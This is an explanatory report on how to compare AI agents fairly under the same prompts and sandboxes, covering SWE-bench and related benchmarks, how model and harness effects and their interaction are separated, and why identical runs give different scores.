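# Comparing AI agents under identical prompts and sandboxes: fairness, confounds and reproducibility

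## What is being compared when two AI agents do the same task

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. On its own, the model only reads and produces text. The program gives it instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the results, which the model uses to choose its next command. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code fix bugs and add features to existing software, while other agents search the web, analyse data or operate a desktop computer. To find out which of two agents is better, evaluators usually give both the same tasks, in the same words and in copies of the same isolated workspace, and count how many each completes.

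Two agents given the same prompt and sandbox can still differ in many ways. One may have many pages of standing instructions and a dozen tools, while the other has one page and a single tool. They may have different time limits or run on different machines, and chance also affects their results. What an evaluator can conclude from the number of tasks each agent completes depends on which of these differences the evaluator has removed.

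The history of one test shows the step from model to agent. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from popular Python projects and asked language models to resolve them. In the first experiments, the model got a single prompt containing the report and some source files picked out by a search program, and had to reply with a finished patch (a list of line changes). The model couldn't look for other files, and in almost half the tasks the search program, with room for 27,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of source code, missed every file that the real fix had changed. Claude 2, the best model tested, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. An agent can search the code itself, open files, try a change and run it.

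### One trial, step by step

A small task from SWE-bench will serve as the example. Django, a Python framework for building websites, had a bug that let usernames end in an invisible line break. It checked usernames against a text pattern ending in `$`, which in Python matches both at the end of the text and just before a final line break. The developers changed two lines of one file, replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes both the bug report and the fix.

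A trial is one attempt at one task. It begins when a runner, the program that organises the evaluation, starts a container, an isolated environment with its own files and installed software that the runner can discard afterwards. Such an environment is generally called a sandbox. Harbor is one such runner, and in its documentation's *Overview*, a task consists of an instruction, an environment and a test script. Here the instruction is the text of the bug report, and the environment holds the Django code as it stood before the fix.

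The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is all the software around the model: the standing instructions (the system prompt), the tools, the loop that calls the model repeatedly, and the rules for trimming conversations that grow too long and for stopping. It starts by sending the model the system prompt, then descriptions of the available tools, then the bug report. The model replies with text that includes a request to use a tool, perhaps a command that searches the code for "UsernameValidator". The model runs nothing itself, so the harness recognises the request, executes the command in the container, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The next reply might request to open the file that the search found, and the one after that to change the two lines.

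How the model makes that change depends on the harness. The mini-SWE-agent harness provides only a command shell, so the model has to write a shell command that rewrites the lines. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier harness with a viewer that shows up to 100 numbered lines of a file at a time and an edit command that replaces a numbered range. If a syntax checker finds certain errors in the edit, the harness discards it and prompts the model to try again. The model therefore reads and writes different text in each harness, even when the bug and the correction are the same.

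*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop formally. At each step the trial has a state s, which covers the conversation so far and any stored memory. The harness selects and formats part of this state as c(s). The model draws an action a from a probability distribution π(a | c(s)). The environment returns an observation o, and the harness builds the next state from s, a and o. The model therefore receives only c(s), and information from earlier steps reaches it only if the harness sends it again. Because the model draws its action at random, a second, identical trial can take a different path and end differently.

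A stopping rule ends the loop when the model declares the work finished or the trial hits a limit on steps, time, money or conversation length. Yang and colleagues allowed $4 per task, and their harness submitted whatever edits existed when a trial went over. Limits are part of the test, so a comparison needs a policy for scoring trials that reach them. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) score these trials like any other, and most of them fail. They exclude a trial only when an infrastructure fault ended it.

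The last component is the grader, which in SWE-bench is a set of tests that the model has not seen. Some of them fail on the old code and pass once the bug is properly fixed. For the Django task, such a test would submit a username with a line break at the end and check that it is rejected. The other tests passed before the fix and must still pass after it. The trial passes only if every test does, and the agent's own account of its work does not affect the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same point with a flight-booking agent, whose last message may report a booking, though the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

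### From trials to a score

A configuration is one model in one harness with one fixed set of settings, on one set of tasks. A run is one attempt by a configuration at every task in the set, and the pass rate is the share of tasks that the grader accepts. This report gives differences between pass rates in percentage points, or points for short, because relative percentages mislead. On a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, the model GPT-4 Turbo passed 18% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 11% with a plain command shell, a gain of 7 points, or 21 tasks. Yang and colleagues note that this is a relative increase of 64%, which makes the same gain sound much larger.

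The introduction to their paper reports an even larger gap over the plain shell, 10.7 points. SWE-agent's prompt normally includes a demonstration, a worked example of how to use the commands. The 10.7-point figure compares SWE-agent with its demonstration to the shell without one, which passed 7.3%. The demonstration is a confound, meaning a difference between the compared conditions, other than the one under study, that can also change the result. When the interface is the only difference, the gap is 7.0 points if both have a demonstration and 9.0 points if neither does (16.3% against 7.3%).

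### Four different questions

Asking which agent is better can mean any of four questions, and a published pass rate is seldom labelled with the one it answers. Zhang and colleagues criticize the usual practice of reporting one score per model and benchmark and crediting it to the model, although the model and a harness produced it together. Their notation, in which B(M, H) is the score of model M in harness H, helps keep the questions separate.

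Someone choosing between two models, or studying the effect of a new training method, wants to compare B(M1, H) with B(M2, H). In this locked-harness comparison, the harness stays the same and only the model changes. The SWE-bench maintainers publish a leaderboard of this kind, called Bash Only, on which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent. A higher-ranked model passes more of these tasks in this harness, but the order could differ in another harness. Whether it is fair to use one harness for all models, when some developers built a different one for theirs, is a separate dispute.

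The maker of a harness instead keeps the model fixed and compares B(M, H1) with B(M, H2), which is a harness swap. The result holds for the model tested but may not hold for another. When Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses, one harness trailed on one model and led on another.

A company about to buy a coding agent has less use for either comparison. It will get a model and a harness together, so it needs to compare B(M1, H1) with B(M2, H2), the complete products as their makers ship them. The full SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which admits systems of any design, is closest to this. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) calls this downstream evaluation and calls for reporting the price in dollars alongside accuracy, because the buyer will pay it. For the scientific question about models, the paper favors leaving dollars out, because a measurement should not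 change when prices fall.

Comparing two products doesn't show whether the model or the harness caused the difference in their scores. Suppose product 1 passes 60% of the tasks and product 2 passes 52%, and no one has tested product 2's model in product 1's harness. If that combination passed 60%, changing the harness alone would close the gap. If it passed 52%, the harness would have made no difference to that model's score, and the 8-point gap would appear only when the model changed too. The two published scores are consistent with either result and with anything in between. Adding more tasks would make both scores more precise, but it wouldn't separate the effects of the model and the harness, because the combination would still be untested. Even testing it might not settle the question, since product 1's model could respond differently to a change of harness.

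The narrowest of the four questions is how much a single component contributes. To answer it, the evaluator changes that component and holds the model, the rest of the harness and the tasks fixed. Yang and colleagues did this with SWE-agent. Removing the edit command lowered the pass rate from 18.0% to 10.3%. Removing the special search commands lowered it to 15.7%, a loss of seven tasks, which is small enough that chance could matter. Replacing the search commands with a version that showed results one at a time lowered it to 12.0%, worse than having no search commands, because the model tended to page through every match and could use up its budget or context window doing so. Part of the search tool's apparent effect was therefore due to the stopping rule.

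Such results support conclusions only about the part tested, in that harness and with that model. Their effects can't be added up to explain the whole advantage, because the parts depend on one another. SWE-agent without its edit command did no better than the plain shell, so removing that one command erased the entire 7-point advantage. When Yang and colleagues instead changed only the file display, showing the model whole files rather than 100 lines at a time, the score fell by 5.3 points. The separate losses sum to far more than the total gain.

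### The usual benchmarks and runners

Most of the experiments on coding agents use some version of SWE-bench. According to SWE-bench's site, Lite is a 300-task subset for cheaper evaluation, and Verified is a 500-task subset that human reviewers filtered; Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, and Multimodal has 480 tasks whose descriptions include visual elements. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes SWE-bench Pro as a more recent benchmark with harder and longer tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, citing faulty tests and models that had seen the answers in training, and recommended Pro instead. Researchers, including Liu and Han, still use Verified for controlled experiments.

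Terminal-Bench covers a broader range of command-line work, such as compiling code, training models and configuring systems. Version 2.0 has 89 handmade tasks, each with an instruction, a container, tests and a reference solution. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) explains that it also comes with a reference harness, Terminus 2, that works with any model. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants. Answering them requires web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning, and the grader checks a short final answer.

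Inspect and Harbor are two open-source runners that come up often. *Inspect*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, builds an evaluation from a dataset, a solver that produces the answers and a scorer that grades them. The solver can be a single model call, an agent built from Inspect's own parts or an outside product such as Claude Code, so Inspect can be used to compare either models or products. Harbor runs trials in containers and can combine several agents, models and sets of tasks in one job. Harbor's *Core Concepts* defines an agent as a program that completes tasks, so a finished product can be tested as a single agent. Anthropic calls a runner an "evaluation harness" and the software around the model an "agent harness", so "harness" in the literature can mean either.

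Research on these comparisons is recent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), credits SWE-agent in 2024 with the first empirical demonstration that redesigning the interface can raise an unchanged model's score. Two months after SWE-agent appeared, Kapoor and colleagues showed how easily such gains can be credited to the wrong cause. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, they compared elaborate agents that plan, debug and reflect with a simple method that called the same model again, up to five times, whenever its program failed the example tests. With slightly more randomness on each retry, the simple method was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents, one of which cost over 50 times as much. They concluded that evaluators must control for cost, because otherwise anyone can raise accuracy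 by paying for retries and attribute the gain to a better design. In 2026 several groups began to compare whole harnesses while keeping the model fixed, and Zhang and colleagues called for researchers to report the harness in every comparison. Most of these comparisons used one or two runs of each combination of model and harness. Liu and Han added a control that the earlier ones lacked by rerunning the same configuration unchanged to measure how much its score varied.

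## Whether a score belongs to the model, the harness or the pair

The scores of two finished products leave open whether the model or the harness made the difference. An evaluator who runs every model in every harness can go further and divide each score into parts:

score = average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + noise

A model's main effect is the difference between its average score across the harnesses and the overall average for every combination tested. A harness's main effect is the difference between its average score across the models and that same overall average. The interaction is how much better or worse a model does in a particular harness than the two main effects together would predict. Noise is the variation between repeated runs with the same settings.

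### Two models in two harnesses

Four of Liu and Han's published scores, from two harnesses, give a small example. One harness is the shell-only mini-SWE-agent. The other is OpenCode, an open-source coding agent with tools for reading, searching and editing files, a longer system prompt and automatic trimming of the conversation. Liu and Han used 447 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and could score 445 of them. The DeepSeek scores are averages of two runs, and the Qwen scores come from one run each.

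| Pass rate (%) | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 70.1 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8 | 83.6 | 82.7 |
| Average | 80.55 | 76.85 | 78.7 |

DeepSeek's average is 4.0 points above the overall average of 78.7%, and Qwen's is 4.0 points below it. The harness effects are +1.85 points for mini-SWE-agent and −1.85 for OpenCode. From these main effects alone, Qwen should score 78.7 − 4.0 + 1.85 = 76.55% in mini-SWE-agent. It scored 79.3%, so the interaction is +2.75 points. With two models and two harnesses, the interaction has the same size for every pair. It is positive for Qwen in mini-SWE-agent and DeepSeek in OpenCode, and negative for the other two pairs.

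Scores are on average 3.7 points higher in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, but the effect differs by model. Qwen scored 9.2 points higher in mini-SWE-agent, while DeepSeek scored 1.8 points lower. The gap between the models therefore depends on the harness. DeepSeek leads by 2.5 points in mini-SWE-agent and by 13.5 in OpenCode. Of the 13.5-point lead, 8.0 points are the difference between the models' main effects. The other 5.5 come from the interaction between model and harness, so they can't be credited to either alone.

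The four scores are not enough to distinguish interaction from noise, and the evidence for DeepSeek's side of the reversal is weak. Its two harnesses were 0.2 points apart in the first run and 3.4 in the second, and the 1.8-point average is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence for Qwen's deficit in OpenCode is much stronger, with a 90% interval of 6 to 12 points. Liu and Han also ran two more models on these tasks. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did 4.7 points better in mini-SWE-agent, while Claude Opus 5.5 did 0.3 points better in OpenCode. A test rejected the hypothesis that the difference between harnesses is the same for all four models (p < 0.001), so Liu and Han give no average for this pair of harnesses. The clearest result in OpenCode's favor is from a separate set of 45 harder tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode passed 27 of them in each of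 two runs, against 21 and 20 for mini-SWE-agent, a lead of 14 points (90% interval 7 to 23).

A likely cause of Qwen's deficit is how OpenCode handles replies that reach the harness's length limit. When Qwen reached the limit in Claude Code, the third harness in the study, the harness prompted it to continue. OpenCode did not, and 34 of its trials ended at the limit, 33 of them in failure. The researchers then reran the 73 tasks where Qwen had hit the limit, twice with each of two limits. OpenCode passed 86 of 146 trials with the lower limit and 99 with the higher one, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.076). Ending a trial at the limit has no effect on a model whose replies never reach it, so a single design choice can help or hurt some models without affecting others.

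### The claim that the harness outweighs the model

Zhang and colleagues make a much stronger claim, which they call the Binding Constraint Thesis. They argue that on long tasks, for leading models of comparable ability, the variance of one model's scores across several harnesses (harness variance) is often as large as the variance of several models' scores in one harness (model variance), or larger. If they are right, a leaderboard that ranks models but lets every entrant choose a harness is to a large extent ranking harnesses.

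In part of their argument, they treat the harness as a controller and the model as the thing it controls, because the model receives only what the harness sends it. They assign the controller three properties: stability, context drift and control lag. A trial is stable if its expected distance from the goal never grows from one step to the next. Context drift is how far the text the model receives has moved from the original task. Control lag is the number of steps between the harness detecting a fault and the model receiving a correction. They argue that a better model makes fewer mistakes but doesn't improve what happens after a mistake, which depends on the harness.

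That last step is doubtful, because a more capable model may well make better use of an error message that the harness passes on. The argument also gives a reason why a harness can matter but no estimate of how much, so the thesis depends on measurements. Zhang and colleagues accept this and say that a grid of long tasks and comparable models in which average MV exceeds average HV would refute the thesis. They also admit that "comparable" has no clean definition yet. They judge it by how close models are on leaderboards, whose scores already depend on harnesses.

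Their first evidence comes from those leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models score within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues report far larger gaps between harnesses on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs models in shared harnesses across nine benchmarks. On a small subset of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passes 68% of tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in the leaderboard's generalist harness. GPT-5 passes 46% and 12%, and the gap for o4-mini is nearly 48 points.

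This evidence is observational. Different teams built the harnesses with different amounts of effort, and the harnesses differ in many ways, so we can't tell which difference caused a gap in scores. SWE-agent was designed to repair repositories, and a generalist harness may lack what that job needs. The ranges also depend on which entries are compared. Six leading models have similar scores partly because they are all near the top. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, compared other entries from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and found a gap of up to 19.4 points between harnesses for one model, but 22.8 points between Claude models in one harness.

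The second piece of evidence is a controlled experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who wrote three harnesses and ran three models twice in each on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 50 steps per trial. The minimal harness keeps the whole history, returns raw error messages and never retries a failed tool. The improved one summarizes old steps, retrieves relevant ones, offers fewer tools and retries after errors. The full one adds a self-check at every step, detection of repeated actions, output validation and a way to roll back.

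| Pass rate (%), mean of two runs | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Average HV is 18.48 squared points, 7.8 times the average MV of 2.37. Three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses give nine cases in which changing the harness could reverse the order of two models, and it did so in six of them.

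Both variances include the interaction, which can be separated by splitting the table into the parts defined above. The harness main effect then accounts for almost nine-tenths of the variance among the nine scores, the model main effect for about 3%, and the interaction, with noise mixed in, for the remaining tenth. The pattern differs from the OpenCode example because every model gained at each step up to the full harness. The rankings reversed because the models' scores were so close that small interactions could reorder them. Three of the six reversals depend on a gap of half a point, which is one trial in 200.

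Zhang and colleagues made two design choices that push the ratio up. They selected models that were within 0.8 points of one another on a coding leaderboard at the time, and harnesses that range from deliberately bare to elaborate. They don't claim that 7.8 holds in general. The experiment does establish that better handling of context and errors, plus checking, can add 8.5 to 13 points to a bare loop under a tight step limit. This fits the logs, in which models in the minimal harness often reached a plausible fix and then ran out of steps or broke other tests while repairing it. The full harness more often caught failed edits and useless test commands before the model submitted.

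Zhang and colleagues also address the objection that better models will soon manage their own context and recovery. They reply that harnesses have grown more elaborate as models have improved, and that automatically redesigning a harness raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. They agree that standardizing on one harness would give a valid ranking for that harness, but argue that any harness suits some models better than others and that fixing one gives up the gains from improving it. They want the harness disclosed either way.

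Another objection is that harnesses matter, but their interactions with models are too small to change a ranking. In response, the researchers cite reversals in their own results and a case on SWE-bench Pro, where adding a search subagent (a second agent that the first can call to look for code) changed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The last objection is that separating a model from its harness is artificial because a deployed agent consists of both. The researchers agree when it comes to deployment, but reply that anyone who uses scores to rank models needs to know the model's own contribution.

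### Three harnesses and five models on GAIA

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) moved the question from code to general-assistant tasks and publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. One harness is ReAct, the standard loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the second, planner-actor-rater, the same model writes a short plan, carries it out, and then judges the answer and can send it back. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes one plan without tools and then follows it in a fresh conversation.

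Five models ran in each harness: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, from least to most capable, along with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5. Each had three attempts at 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2). Of 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 finished without a technical error. These are the Level 2 scores when technical errors count as wrong answers:

| Level 2, % correct | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
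|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 | 59.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Starace had predicted that at least one model would show a gap of at least 10 points between its best and worst harness at Level 1. Haiku's gap was 23 points. Starace also predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the harness, and tested this with a regression that estimates the chance of a correct answer from the model, the harness and the level, while allowing each question its own difficulty. Adding terms for the interaction between model and harness improved the fit significantly (p < 0.0001), so harness effects differ between models, but they don't shrink steadily as capability grows.

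A software fault is one reason to be careful with these numbers. Partway through the study, Anthropic's web-fetching service began returning an error code that its own programming library didn't recognize, which ended attempts early. The fault affected 314 records, all from Claude models in the two planning harnesses. Excluding those attempts raises Opus's Level 2 scores in the planning harnesses to 84% and 82%, while its ReAct score stays at 56%. Its gap between harnesses therefore grows from 14 points to 28, the largest in the study. At Level 1, the same exclusion shrinks Opus's gap from 13 points to 3, because ReAct had been ahead there.

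Counting the lost attempts as wrong gives a gap of 14 points, which is accurate if the agent would have failed every one. The gap is 28 points if they would have gone about as well as the rest. The fault occurred after the harness had trimmed earlier web addresses from the conversation, which happens in long attempts, and these are probably harder than average. The true gap is therefore likely to be between 14 and 28 points.

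The other flaw is that the baseline, ReAct, had different tools. Starace had planned to give all three harnesses the same ones, but ReAct ran as its unmodified reference version, with a web browser instead of the search tool and text editor the others had. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the design of the loop with the choice of tools. Opus's large gap is almost entirely between ReAct and the two planning harnesses. Those two have identical tools, and Opus's scores with them differ at Level 2 by only 4 points, or about 1 after the exclusion.

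That cleaner comparison is still good evidence of interaction, because the better harness depended on the model even though the tools were the same. Haiku scored 20 points higher with planner-actor-rater at Level 2 and 23 points higher at Level 1, while Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor at Level 2.

The remaining predictions were less accurate. Starace expected planner-actor-rater to beat ReAct on hard questions but not on easy ones. At Level 2 it beat ReAct for the Claude models, though for Sonnet the gain was clear only after the exclusion. The gains for Gemini and GPT-5.5 were too small to distinguish from zero. The search tool used each provider's own search service where one existed, which could explain part of this difference between model families. Planner-then-executor didn't show the expected advantage on questions with attached files, but only 16 questions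 had attachments, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all of those at Level 2 correctly in ReAct.

The logs also show that agents worked differently in each harness. At Level 2, ReAct made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt across the models, compared with 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. Attempts that hit a tool error still ended in a correct answer 38% of the time in ReAct, 57% in planner-actor-rater and 51% in planner-then-executor. Gemini in planner-then-executor had the lowest cost per correct answer at Level 2, $0.23, and Sonnet in planner-actor-rater had the highest, $1.20.

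To save money, Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, another departure from the registered plan. A harness that requires a written plan might then make up for some of the missing reasoning. Liu and Han found that this setting can greatly affect a harness comparison. When they turned reasoning off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on their hard tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 in Claude Code and 3 in OpenCode.

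### Finished products usually differ less

Liu and Han used Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode as shipped, except for a few settings they made the same across all three, such as a 300-step limit and no internet access. Seven models attempted the 45 tasks that human annotators had expected to take more than an hour, and four of the seven also attempted the other 447.

No harness was best across all the models. On the hard tasks, each of the three harnesses was best for two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the remaining one. Averaged over all seven models, the harnesses differ by at most 1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, although differences on single models range from 14 points in one direction to 9 in the other. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points on average (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2), even though Claude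 Code sends the most fixed text with every step and mini-SWE-agent the least. Of the twelve differences between two harnesses on a single model, eight are within 5 points with reasonable confidence. The other four all involve OpenCode and the two Qwen models.

A maker's own harness didn't give its model much of an advantage either. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in three runs of Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code was about 2 points ahead, but the difference was not significant after correction. DeepSeek's own command-line agent passed 21 of the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, within the range of 19 to 23 that the other harnesses reached.

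Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran a smaller study of the same kind on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger relative of Terminal-Bench. Qwen 3.6 Plus passed 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and the OpenHands SDK, all open-source agents. MiniMax M2.5 passed 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. The largest difference between harnesses, MiniMax's 8 points, amounts to four tasks, and its 95% interval runs from zero to 18 points. The two models differed by 4 to 10 points within a harness, so the study provides very little evidence about whether the model or the harness has the larger effect.

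Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) used many more tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, so they could measure smaller effects. They repaired SWE-bench Pro, cut it to 642 tasks, and ran three models once each in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and another coding agent called Pi. Depending on the agent, GLM-5.3 passed between 95.6% and 96.6% of tasks and Kimi K3 between 96.0% and 97.7%. Inkling passed 91.6% in OpenCode and 89.9% in mini-SWE-agent, but only 84.1% in Pi. Its deficit in Pi is well beyond chance, and neither of the other models had a similarly large one.

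Dan and colleagues also divided up the variance in the pass-or-fail results of single trials. The task accounts for 31.7%, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29%, and the interaction for 0.36%. The remaining 65% is variation between individual attempts. On the measure that Zhang and colleagues propose, average model variance is about 4.6 times average harness variance here, whereas they found that harness variance was larger. This result doesn't meet their condition for refuting the thesis, because Inkling is plainly weaker than the other two models. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are comparable, but both solve nearly every task, so a harness can do little to improve their scores.

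In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found much larger gaps between mature harnesses. Each task in their benchmark is a chain of 20 requests for changes to one codebase. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous one, and completes the chain if the final code passes every hidden test. They ran four models once each on 58 chains in four harnesses: mini-SWE-agent, Codex CLI (OpenAI's coding agent), the OpenHands SDK and Pi. No model completed more chains in another harness than in mini-SWE-agent, and the 95% interval for the loss excludes zero in five of the twelve comparisons. GLM-5.3-Flash completed 32 chains in mini-SWE-agent, 24 in Pi, 22 in the OpenHands SDK and 15 in Codex CLI, which is 29 percentage points below its mini-SWE-agent result. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 39 in mini-SWE-agent and 31 in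 Codex CLI.

### Why the experiments disagree

The last column below gives the gap between a model's best and worst harness, first for the model with the smallest gap and then for the one with the largest.

| Experiment | Harnesses | Tasks | Attempts per cell | Gap within a model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | three, from bare to elaborate | 100 code repairs | 2 | 8.5 to 13 |
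| Starace | three loop designs | 139 assistant questions | 3 | 4 to 23 (3 to 28 after exclusions) |
| Liu and Han, larger set | three products | 445 code repairs | 1 or 2 | 2 to 9 |
| Vats and Golev | three products | 50 command-line tasks | 1 | 2 to 8 |
| Dan and colleagues | three products | 642 code changes | 1 | 1 to 7.5 |
| Cuadron and Gupta | four products | 58 chains of 20 requests | 1 | 14 to 29 |

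Weak harnesses explain part of the pattern, because a comparison that includes an obviously handicapped harness will find a large gap. The handicap can also come from the adapter, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which the scores of five harnesses running the same model spanned 27.4 points. One harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

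Simplicity alone does not make a harness perform worse, though. mini-SWE-agent has one tool and does nothing to manage long conversations, yet it performs about as well as Claude Code. The step limit may explain why its results differ from those of the minimal harness of Zhang and colleagues, which allowed 50 steps. In one of Liu and Han's configurations, mini-SWE-agent used an average of 141. A harness that wastes steps fails more tasks under a tight limit, but under a generous one the waste mostly costs money.

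The kind of task also matters, and Hu and colleagues have the most direct evidence of this. They ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on three benchmarks. On a 300-task sample of SWE-bench Pro, where most tasks need changes in a few places, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest, Qwen3.7-Max. On ProgramBench, where the agent must write a whole program from scratch, only the strongest models gained consistently from OpenCode, and Qwen3.7-Max gained 8.8 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 0.6 points on SWE-bench Pro and 7.3 on ProgramBench. The difference comes from the tasks, since the models and harnesses were the same.

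Chained requests probably enlarge harness effects further, because one unrepaired error can spoil a whole chain. An agent that gets 97% of requests right and never repairs an error would complete 0.97²⁰, or 54%, of 20-request chains. At 95% it would complete 36%, so a 2-point difference per request becomes an 18-point difference per chain. Real agents repair some errors, so this is only a rough guide, but it may explain why GLM-5.3-Flash could lose 14 to 29 points on chains when Liu and Han found hardly any difference for it on single repairs. The harnesses also differed, apart from mini-SWE-agent, so the tasks may not fully explain the contrast.

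The choice of models is another source of disagreement between studies, since each tests only a few of the many possible model-harness pairings. Inkling in Pi and Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode are large exceptions in tables where the harness otherwise makes little difference, and a study that left them out would have reported that harnesses hardly matter. The evidence is also mixed on whether stronger models need less help from the harness. The narrowing lead on SWE-bench Pro suggests that they do, but the pattern is reversed on ProgramBench, and among the DeepSeek models on SWE-bench Pro, the mid-strength ones gained most.

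Finally, many of these cells are based on a single run. Liu and Han tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each harness on DABstep, a set of data-analysis tasks. Claude Code ranked first of the three harnesses in the first run and last in the second, although nothing had changed.

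## When a difference is more than chance

Claude Code dropped from first to last between Liu and Han's two runs on DABstep, though its score barely changed. In the first run it passed 111 of the 150 tasks, while mini-SWE-agent passed 108 and OpenCode 107. In the second it passed 112, but the other two rose to 114 and 113. Before interpreting a gap of a few tasks between two agents, an evaluator needs to know how much one agent's score varies when the same setup is run again.

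### Why identical runs differ

One cause is deliberate random sampling. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software that serves the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one, so the same prompt should produce the same reply every time.

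Replies vary even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes this mainly to the load on the server. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. An evaluator using an API can't see how busy the server is, so the rounding varies unpredictably. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time, so Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that replies vary because parallel processors finish in a random order. The number and type of GPUs also affect replies, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical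 Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

A rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first. Later text builds on that token, so the two runs drift apart. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, traced an example in two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0. The task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages in Django's Paginator class. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, added the new code in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

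Runs usually split early. With another model, DeepSWE-preview, the median split came at the 5th token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature 0, so lowering the temperature only delayed the split.

Hosted models can also change between runs. DeepSeek retired V4-Flash during Liu and Han's study, and the same API name now serves V4.1-Flash, which they treat as a separate model. Other changes are harder to notice. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) that a provider can change a model's build or request routing at any time, even if the evaluator has fixed the model name and harness version.

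### How far scores move

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation with three open-weight models in two harnesses: nano-agent, a minimal one they wrote, and R2E-Gym, which has more features. They ran each of the six configurations on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times at a temperature suited to the model and ten times at temperature 0, for a total of 60,000 trials. The table gives the average pass rate over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

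| Model and harness | Suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

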